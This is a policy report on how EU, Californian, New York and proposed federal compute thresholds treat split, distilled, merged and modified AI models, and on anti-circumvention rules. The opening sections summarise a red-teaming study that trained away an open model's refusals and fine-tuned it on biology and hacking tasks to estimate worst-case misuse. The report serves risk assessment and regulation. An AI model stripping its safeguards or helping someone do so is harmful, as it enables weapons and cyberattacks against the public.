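The researchers used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing harmful requests. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology questions, and trained another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges (security puzzles set in practice systems). They compared the resulting models with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

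The biology version improved substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the others. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests an existing open model did about as well as gpt-oss had before the extra training.

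The cyber version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was small enough to be due to chance, and it stayed below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model hadn't refused cyber tasks in the first place, and that browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work on its own. Using more computation on each answer didn't help much. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

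OpenAI was testing its own product and wanted to release it, but the study is more demanding than a test of the model as released. The researchers didn't fine-tune the other open models, so they probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might have achieved more. The finding is about a 2025 model, and the researchers warn that even small open models may eventually reach High.

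Cursor gained much more from its extra training than OpenAI did in cybersecurity. The two cases aren't directly comparable, but Cursor likely gained more because it used several times its base model's compute and because Kimi had more left to learn about Cursor's kind of work than gpt-oss had about working independently. A modifier can probably add more with a given amount of compute when the original developer left more useful training undone.

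### The gap between open and closed models

The closer the best open models are to the best closed ones, the less capability someone modifying an open model has to add to match them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had been about four months behind closed models on average since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

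In cybersecurity the gap is probably a little wider. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short security tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

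Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities between open and frontier models at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, but remained well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

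Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It acknowledges that some outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would make the gap on private benchmarks look too large. Even if the gap were doubled, it would be less than a year and a half.

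AISI says its tests probably underestimate open models slightly, because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. It also didn't repeat OpenAI's experiment of training a model for use in attacks. People with access to an open model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, so safeguards don't make up for this missing evidence.

### Leaving knowledge out before training

A developer can make a dangerous ability harder to add to a model by removing the relevant text from its pre-training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested this on several models of 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out material related to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering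 did no observable harm to unrelated abilities.

However, the attack used only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula, and $1 million would buy nearly 60,000 times as much compute at the prices above. A larger model needs more compute per token, but an attacker with that much money would be more likely to run out of suitable text than of compute. Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who lack specialist data, and it may not stop a well-funded group.

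Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous material supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation because a browser was one of the main sources of improvement in OpenAI's biology experiment.

OpenAI tried a milder measure with gpt-oss, filtering out some hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets roughly in half. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same cut. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction brought no easy benefit, but add that attackers may not gain much by putting the data back. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data is very different from removing almost all of it. But it suggests that a rule requiring developers to filter their data would have to specify how thoroughly.

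Filtering is harder in cybersecurity because an attacker needs many of the same skills as an ordinary programmer. A developer can't remove those skills without ruining the model for legitimate users.

### The modifier or the original developer

For most modified models, a rule is more useful if it applies to the original developer than to the modifier. A small amount of fine-tuning or a new tool mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pre-training and earlier reinforcement learning. Original developers are also far fewer than modifiers, and only they can filter the pre-training data or decide not to publish the weights. They can also test what others might do with the model, as OpenAI did. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A buffer makes particular sense for open-weight models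 because tools and the use of computation at answer time will keep improving after release, and a count of training compute includes neither.

A company like Cursor needs different treatment. It added several times the compute used to train the base model, along with its own data and training methods, and Moonshot couldn't have tested for abilities that didn't exist yet. Such a company resembles an original developer, except that it starts from an existing model. Its further training also uses a large amount of compute, so a threshold can cover it if the law counts that compute.

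The hardest case is a modifier who uses scarce specialist data and little compute to add one narrow, dangerous skill. The modifier is responsible for much of the added danger, but a compute threshold won't identify them, and registering everyone who fine-tunes a model would be impractical. Duties on the original developer can make the modifier's job harder, mainly in fields that depend on knowledge the developer can filter out. These duties only help if the law covers the developer, and on the estimate above, Kimi K2.5 falls below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American one.

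## How current laws count divided, distilled and modified models

Every law with a compute threshold counts more than a model's first training run. The laws differ on whose compute counts, which matters when several companies contribute to one model. The EU includes the compute used to train any weights that a developer builds on, but it exempts most companies that modify someone else's model. California and New York mainly count the compute that a developer has used itself. None of these laws counts the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher.

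### What the EU adds together

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to cumulative compute. According to recital 111, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the detailed rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

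The Commission changed some of the numbers before publishing the final guidelines. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft set the test for general-purpose models at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as the technology develops, but in May 2026 the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 version.

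The guidelines count a single company's training of a model together, even if the company divides it into stages. The Act's duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run counts as work on the same model, even after release. So does work that others do on the provider's behalf. Two stages of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

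Spreading a run over several sites doesn't lower the compute total either, because the guidelines count the operations of every chip used, wherever it is. The provider must estimate the total before the large run starts and keep monitoring it afterwards. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

Providers only have to estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgement. A company that honestly estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

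Counting later work on a model as part of that model can also favour the provider. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers their whole lifecycle. A company that keeps training an old model may therefore get more time than one that starts a new model.

### Synthetic data and distillation in the EU

If a developer trains on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, the compute used to generate the data counts towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, including the compute for discarded samples. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts. The compute for publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. A developer who generates data and then publishes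 it can apparently leave out the compute used to generate it.

This rule covers part of the compute used in distillation. It applies no matter who ran the model that wrote the text, so it should count the compute used to generate answers that the student model's developer buys from another company. But the guidelines expressly exclude the compute used to train the teacher model, which is usually far larger.

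The rule adds little to the total for the 30-billion-parameter student from the section on distillation. Pre-training took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the upper estimate of 400 billion distilled tokens, training on them took 7.2 × 10²² FLOP, and a teacher with 300 billion active parameters would use 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP to generate them. The total is about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the systemic-risk threshold. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the law counted even a tenth of that, the student would cross the threshold.

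The exclusion is practical because a student's developer often can't know how much compute was used to train the teacher. Counting the teacher's full training compute toward each of its students, which can number in the thousands, would also put tiny models above the threshold. But with the exclusion, the count is a very poor guide to how much a student gained from its teacher.

A smaller version that a company distills from its own model is harder to classify. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they define "model" broadly. Under that definition, a distilled version might be part of the original model's lifecycle and share its systemic-risk status. Yet the guidelines also exclude the teacher's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The broad definition probably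 matters more for a provider's own versions, but the text doesn't settle the point.

For models without systemic risk, the guidelines also have a narrower measure that counts only training compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The difference could be large for reinforcement learning. In the INTELLECT-2 project, generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. Those attempts are a kind of private synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count towards the 10²⁵ threshold, but it probably doesn't count under the narrower measure.

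### The one-third rule for modifiers

A company that modifies another company's model in principle becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

The limit is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute with a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than one third of the base model's training compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently exceed that limit and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

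For a large base model, however, one third of the original training compute can exceed the systemic-risk threshold itself. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company that trained a new model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, but if it used the same amount of compute to improve Llama, it would stay below the one-third limit. That much compute would cost about $17 million at the chip prices used in the previous section.

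The Commission says that the original provider of a systemic-risk model can't reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the risk. This suggests that the provider's own risk assessment should cover smaller modifications. That makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, but it's much less convincing for 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations of further training by a company that may have its own data and methods.

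A modifier who doesn't know the base model's compute and can't estimate it uses a substitute limit. If the base model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Otherwise it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. These limits are usually stricter than the normal one, which is a third of the base model's actual compute. For Llama, the substitute would be nearly four times lower than the normal limit. For Kimi K2.5, using the previous section's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be nearly 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out or estimate the base model's compute, and a developer that keeps it secret can leave its customers with more duties.

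On the previous section's estimates, the compute Cursor used for Composer 2 easily exceeds the one-third limit, which is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi. Even if the narrower measure excluded four fifths of Cursor's compute because it was spent generating attempts, 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would remain. Cursor is therefore probably the model's provider if it offers Composer 2 in the EU.

Cursor would then also have to consider the 10²⁵ threshold. When a developer starts from existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train them, which brings Composer 2 to about 2.3 × 10²⁵. Cursor could argue that its model is too specialised in programming to be general-purpose, but that would be hard to show for a model built on a broad base like Kimi.

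A modifier that becomes a provider has less paperwork than a developer that starts from scratch, because its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data only have to cover the modification. But if the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### Modifications that nobody has to report

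Under the EU's two rules, a modified model can apparently cross the systemic-risk threshold without anyone having a duty to notify the Commission. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and another company modifies it using 2 × 10²⁴ more. The modified model's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold of 10²⁵. But the modifier has added 22% to the original compute, so under the one-third test it isn't a provider, and the original company's own model is still below the threshold. With a single modifier, this can happen only if the base model took more than 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, since adding a third to a smaller model's compute wouldn't reach 10²⁵.

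A chain of modifiers widens the gap. If four companies in a row each add 30% of all the compute used so far, the final model has 1.3⁴, or about 2.86, times the compute of the base model. A base model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is then enough to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

The guidelines don't define "original model", and whether any of the four companies becomes a provider depends on its meaning. The term could refer to the version each company received or to the model at the start of the chain.

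| Modifier | Compute added (first model = 1) | Total so far | Share of the version received | Share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 1.30 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 0.39 | 1.69 | 30% | 39% |
| Third | 0.51 | 2.20 | 30% | 51% |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 2.86 | 30% | 66% |

If each modification is compared with the version received, none of the four exceeds one third of that version's compute. If each is compared with the first model, the last three exceed one third. Companies can easily stay under the limit even on this stricter reading, because it counts each modification separately. Four companies that each added 30% of the first model's compute would bring the total compute to 2.2 times the original, and none would count as a provider on either reading.

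The European Commission could argue that a modification below the one-third threshold still changed the model significantly, because that threshold is only an indicative criterion. Cooperation between the companies also matters. If one company has a model developed for it by others and puts it on the market, that company is the provider. When a consortium does so, its coordinator is usually the provider. The rules are much harder to apply to a chain of companies that work separately, each improving the best open model it can find.

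Merging raises the same problem. The guidelines count the compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model, so a model merged from the base and five specialists described earlier, with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP between them, would cross the threshold. However, an outsider who merged them would use far less than a third of the compute behind any one of them, and the guidelines don't make clear whether that outsider would be a provider.

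### Whose compute counts in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act use the same clause to count compute. In the Californian version, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the total includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks.

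A developer can't avoid the American threshold by dividing its own training into stages. Two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold, and the laws apply as soon as training begins if the developer intends to use that much. The laws also count integer operations, so switching from floating-point to integer arithmetic doesn't avoid the threshold.

The law is less clear when company A trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and an unconnected company B adds another 6 × 10²⁵. The counting clause includes "the original training run" without requiring that the same developer carried it out. The most natural reading is that B's model has a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is a "frontier model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative, covering initial training and later modifications, but doesn't specify whose compute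 counts.

But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the laws define separately as a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A and B have each used only 6 × 10²⁵. On this reading, B's product is a frontier model, but neither A nor B is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report or report incidents.

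B's opponents could argue that B "used" A's compute by starting from A's weights, since the definition of a developer refers back to the threshold, which includes the original run. This seems the weaker interpretation, because the legislatures would hardly have needed a separate test of what the person used if the model's total were enough. The wording is still open to dispute, but New York could make it clearer without new legislation, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the state's new AI office adopt rules to implement the law.

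The two states' laws differ when A and B work together. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines "person" to include a joint venture and a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B planned the two stages jointly, New York could treat them as one person who used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. SB 53's own definitions don't define "person", so a Californian court would have to look elsewhere to decide whether A and B count as one.

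*California SB 53* (2025) doesn't expressly combine the compute of two subsidiaries of one company that each train half of a model. The law defines affiliates as persons who control one another or are under common control, but its definition of a large developer uses the term only to add up revenue.

For small modifications, both states rely on the original developer. Someone who fine-tunes a frontier model with a few chips hasn't used 10²⁶ operations, so they have no duties. The original developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model. It has considerable discretion over which changes count as substantial, since a large developer's safety framework describes how the company decides this.

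The original developer may also have to report incidents involving versions of its model that others have modified, although it may know little about them. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that when Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act, she noted that large developers may describe the limits of what they know in such cases.

Neither state's counting clause mentions distillation or synthetic data. Compute used to generate attempts for reinforcement learning probably counts, because the clause names reinforcement learning. It is more doubtful whether compute used to generate text for training a student model counts, and the teacher's training is a separate run for a separate model. A frontier developer's own distilled model is outside these rules too, unless the student's training alone passes 10²⁶ operations. In the EU, by contrast, the student may count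 as part of the original model.

### The federal bill's wording

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, copies most of California's counting clause but defines the developer more loosely. In the US House of Representatives text, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained or started training a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. The definition doesn't specify how much of that power the entity must have used itself. Company B would have a weaker case for falling outside this definition, because its model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶.

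The same wording might also be too broad, since someone who briefly fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could be said to have trained a frontier model. The practical effect would be limited, because the duty to write a safety framework applies only to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue over the previous three years.

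Another drafting problem is how the bill defines modifications. California counts "other material modifications", while the bill counts any "other substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is *deployed*. Its examples are releasing the weights, adding a feature or letting users fine-tune the model. These changes take little or no training compute, and a base model that is still below the threshold isn't a frontier model. Taken literally, the definition could leave out continued pre-training by a second company, which is one of the most compute-intensive ways to improve a model.

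A court would probably try to avoid that result, but it would be better if the rewrite Trahan has announced used a separate term for modifications that involve training.

### SB 1047's limit for fine-tuning

California's vetoed SB 1047 took a different approach to those who modify existing models. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have covered two kinds of model from 2027 onward. One was a model trained with more than a set amount of compute, at a cost of over $100 million. The other was a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with more than a second amount of compute. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have set both amounts.

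A fixed limit for fine-tuning avoids the odd result in the Llama example because it doesn't rise with the size of the base model. Under the EU's rule, someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP can add 10²⁶ FLOP before passing the one-third limit. SB 1047's regulator could have set a lower, fixed limit for modifiers without changing the main threshold.

But this second limit applied only to fine-tuned versions of models that the bill already covered. Kimi K2.5 used far too little training compute to be covered under any threshold near 10²⁶. Developers modifying a model one after another could also have each added slightly less compute than a fixed limit allowed.

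SB 1047 also defined "post-training modification" broadly, to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. These changes add little or nothing to a compute count, so a law meant to cover them has to name them.

### New York's clause on distilled models

The first version of the RAISE Act was the only one of these laws to deal with distillation directly. In the 2025 text from the New York State Senate, a model counted as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

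At the previous section's prices, $5 million buys about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 1/29 of the main threshold. The clause would have covered many student models that a compute threshold alone does not. It would not have covered the 30-billion-parameter student, which would cost only about $4 million to train.

The clause also had limited reach because the Act's duties applied only to large developers. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that these were developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that had trained only a single $6 million student fell below that threshold. The clause would mainly have affected big companies selling smaller versions of their own models, and perhaps a rich competitor that had trained many expensive students.

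The definition of distillation left further gaps. A version of the bill on the New York State Senate site defines it as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Each part of that definition would have caused trouble:

- Supervised learning means learning from examples with known answers, so a teacher that only grades attempts during reinforcement learning probably falls outside.
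- The student has to be smaller than its teacher, but commercial developers often don't publish the size of their models, and some students are larger.
- Somebody has to decide when two models have similar capabilities, which takes testing and an agreed standard.
- The teacher has to be above the main threshold, so a student of a distilled model doesn't count.

The last gap is important for open models. If one company distils a leading American model and publishes the result, the clause does not cover anyone who learns from the published model.

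New York removed its distillation test in an amendment that Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms this and reports that the amendment also removed the cost test for frontier models. Hochul's stated objection to the bill was much more general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her as writing that it would impose broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". A longer extract in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025) shows that she also wanted developers to publish safety frameworks based on standardised criteria.

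Neither passage mentions distillation. City & State New York (2025) describes Hochul's proposal as a complete rewrite of the bill, and the final version largely follows California's language. The distillation clause probably disappeared because California's law had no equivalent, so its removal is only weak evidence that New York's lawmakers considered such a rule unworkable or unnecessary.

Some legal guides still describe the old text of New York's law. In August 2026, the online version of A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* still included the distillation clause in its definition of a frontier model. An article in the National Law Review, written before the amendment passed, combines the new $500 million revenue test with the old rules on cost and distillation. A company that relied on either could wrongly conclude that New York covers its distilled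 models.

### What the rules catch and miss

The table assumes that every developer reports honestly and that no single contribution crosses the threshold alone. "Caught" means that the law counts the combined compute and imposes duties on someone.

| Case | EU (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) | FRONTIER Act as introduced (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer trains in stages or at several sites | Caught | Caught | Caught |
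| Companies with the same owner each train a part | Caught if one of them has the model developed for it | Unclear in California, probably caught in New York | Unclear |
| An outsider merges separately trained models | Compute counts, but unclear who is the provider | Missed, unless the companies act in concert (New York) | Unclear |
| A student learns from another company's model | Generating private data counts; the teacher's training is missed | Missed | Missed |
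| A company distils its own larger model | Probably caught | Missed | Missed |
| Someone fine-tunes a covered model slightly | Missed | Missed | Unclear |
| One company adds a lot of training to another's model | Caught if it adds more than a third | Probably missed | Probably caught, if its training counts as a modification |
| Several independent companies modify a model in turn | Unclear, probably missed if each adds less than a third | Missed | Unclear |
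| Someone adds tools or uses more computation per answer | Missed | Missed | Missed |

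## What an anti-circumvention clause could and could not reach

Lawmakers have four main ways to deal with people who rearrange their affairs to stay under a legal threshold. They can ban splitting, disregard arrangements made to avoid a filing, require that an arrangement have some substance apart from its legal effect, or let a regulator change the threshold. The first three can work against a developer who splits a single training run, but they do little about one who has an ordinary reason to use less compute, as most developers who distil or fine-tune models do. Changing the threshold can reach that developer, but it also affects everyone else.

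### Bans on splitting

The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms, which it identifies partly by thresholds for size and number of users. Under Article 13, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services "in order to circumvent" those thresholds. The ban covers contractual, commercial, technical and any other means, so a similar clause for AI could cover a training run divided between two subsidiaries or between two data centres.

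To show a breach, the European Commission has to prove that the company split its services to avoid the gatekeeper thresholds. But Article 13 also says that splitting doesn't prevent the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper, so the company may still have to meet the duties even if it is never fined. The Commission can also demand information as soon as it suspects a split.

The Act has applied only since May 2023, so there is little experience with this ban. A dispute from that year suggests that a good definition can make proof of motive unnecessary. Apple argued that its Safari browser was three separate services, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, but the Commission treated it as one.

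American banking law has a much longer record. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers make several smaller deposits instead. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime if done "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The customer commits the offence even though the bank has the duty to report, and even if the money is lawful. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw.

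In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court held in 1994 that prosecutors had to prove not only that a customer split up cash transactions to avoid bank reports, but also that the customer knew this structuring was illegal. Congress removed the second requirement the same year, according to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. An AI law could avoid the same problem by requiring proof that a developer meant to escape a duty, but not that it knew the method was forbidden.

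Convictions for structuring seem to be rare. In July 2026 TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement data, listed four for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. That count may leave out cases in which structuring was a secondary charge, so it is a poor measure of how well the law deters people.

Intent to evade a threshold is probably easier to prove for split cash deposits than for split training runs. Someone with $15,000 rarely has a good reason to deposit it in two halves on consecutive days, but a developer can have good reasons to divide a run, such as faulty chips, a shortage of electricity or better data for the later stages.

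### Disregarding arrangements made to avoid a filing

US merger law is a closer parallel. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) requires companies to notify the competition agencies before a large merger and then wait, because a completed merger is hard to undo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), officials disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law "to the substance of the transaction". They therefore have to show both that the parties meant to avoid notification and that what they actually did required it.

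In the best-known case, Toshiba needed money quickly in March 2016 and agreed to sell its medical subsidiary to Canon. Waiting for the agencies to review the sale would have delayed the payment past the end of Toshiba's financial year. So a newly created company bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid about $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to take control later. Neither purchase by itself required a filing. Canon filed before using its options, but by then Toshiba had been paid and given up the business.

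Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each. The total was less than 0.1% of the price of the deal, which would hardly deter companies of that size.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later explained that they judge purpose by asking whether the benefit that led the parties to choose the structure came from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish for quick payment may have been legitimate, but the structure brought quick payment only because it delayed the filing. The staff don't treat a structure as an avoidance device if it saves tax for reasons unrelated to the filing and the parties avoid the filing only incidentally.

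This test would work reasonably well for AI. Suppose a developer hands a half-finished run to a sister company so that training can continue before its safety framework is ready. The developer's motive is speed, but it gains time only by escaping the duty, so the test would catch the arrangement. If it hands the run over because the sister company has spare chips, the benefit has nothing to do with the law, and the test would allow the arrangement.

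The requirement of substance limits the rule much more. According to the FTC staff, a buyer that deliberately keeps its share purchase below the threshold doesn't violate the rule, because the purchase really is below the threshold. An informal FTC staff opinion takes the same approach to a company sale whose parties clearly knew its structure would avoid a filing. By analogy, a developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP purely to escape the American laws is safe, since there is no larger run for a regulator to uncover.

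*When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls enforcement of the rule sporadic. In the late 1980s, several investors had an investment bank buy shares for them to keep their own holdings below the threshold, which was then $15 million. One of them, Donald Trump, agreed to pay $750,000. The construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in its target, then formed a partnership that bought more, and later paid a $760,000 penalty. These cases all settled and involved fairly blatant conduct, so they don't show how a court would decide a close case.

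They do suggest what evidence a regulator should look for. HSF Kramer's list includes an intermediary with no real stake in the deal, ownership that changes hands again after the review, and a series of steps that would have needed a filing if the parties had taken them all at once. In AI, a regulator might find a company that trains a model for a few weeks, bears none of the cost and then returns the weights.

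A current dispute shows how a company can get much of what it wants from an acquisition without making one that the law counts. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a maker of AI chips, and hired its founder and main engineers. The companies apparently didn't file under the merger rules, because neither a non-exclusive licence nor hiring counts as an acquisition. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia might have broken the avoidance rule.

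HSF Kramer disagrees, pointing out that Groq still operates and can license the same technology to others. The firm advises on mergers and so has an interest in a narrow rule, but its argument fits the earlier cases, in which the buyers eventually acquired the shares. Distillation raises a similar difficulty because the student's developer obtains much of the value of the teacher's training without doing that training or acquiring the model. A regulator who looks at the substance still won't find a larger run by the student's developer.

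### Testing for economic substance

Tax authorities can also challenge transactions that have no real effect except to reduce tax. Section 7701(o) of the US tax code, which Congress added in 2010, requires that the transaction change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way" and that the taxpayer have a "substantial purpose" for it, in both cases apart from the effect on federal income tax. A taxpayer who fails either test loses the tax benefit. Taxpayers usually bear the burden of proof, whereas an AI regulator would probably have to prove its case unless the law said otherwise.

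According to slides by the law firm Pillsbury, a transaction can be a sham in substance even if it actually took place. Some courts also divide a transaction into parts and reject only the part whose only purpose is to save tax. Pillsbury cites *ACM Partnership v. Commissioner*, a 1998 federal appeals court decision, as an example.

This approach would be useful when developers have a legitimate reason to cooperate but divide the work to stay under the threshold. For example, two companies might want to pool medical data that neither can share directly, but each might stop at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP only because of the threshold. A court could accept that the partnership is genuine and still add their compute together.

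The test is much weaker against a developer who actually uses less compute. A student model costs less to train and run, so its developer would have good reason to build it even if no threshold existed. The same is true of most fine-tuned models.

Under tax law, the penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax, but 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a developer who had told the regulator about an arrangement that later turned out to break the anti-circumvention rule.

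### Affiliates and liability

A company can also use its corporate structure to keep penalties away from the affiliate that has the money. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and the structure would have frustrated recovery. This provision concerned who pays for a violation, so it would have done little about affiliates that each stayed below the threshold and therefore had no duty to violate.

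A law that adds up affiliates' compute needs a sound definition of "affiliate", and the FRONTIER Act's is defective. The US House text defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or has the corresponding relationship through one. Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns its subsidiary directly. The same wording appears in an earlier discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). A court would probably read the definition more sensibly, but adding "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

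The bill's registration duty is better drafted in one respect, since it bars a large frontier developer from developing a frontier model "in whole or in part" without a current disclosure statement. The developer therefore can't avoid registering by training only part of such a model. The phrase doesn't cover two companies that have never crossed the threshold, because neither is a frontier developer.

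### Powers to change the threshold

A regulator that lowers a threshold doesn't have to prove anything about a developer's motives. It only has to justify the new number.

The European Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's threshold. SB 1047 would also have let its regulator update its compute thresholds, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act as introduced allows the official in charge only to "increase" its thresholds, including those for revenue and spending.

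That restriction fits badly with the bill's criteria, which require the official to choose the level that best separates dangerous models and developers from harmless ones. As training methods improve, the official could conclude that this level has fallen but have no power to lower the threshold.

The procedure is also slow, because a new threshold takes effect at least 180 days after publication and reviews can be two years apart. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 42% in 180 days and by a factor of nine in two years.

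Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey that found US agencies were more likely to review their rules if they had a clear deadline. All the agencies said such reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. So a fixed review date seems worth having, although AI rules probably need review more often than every two years.

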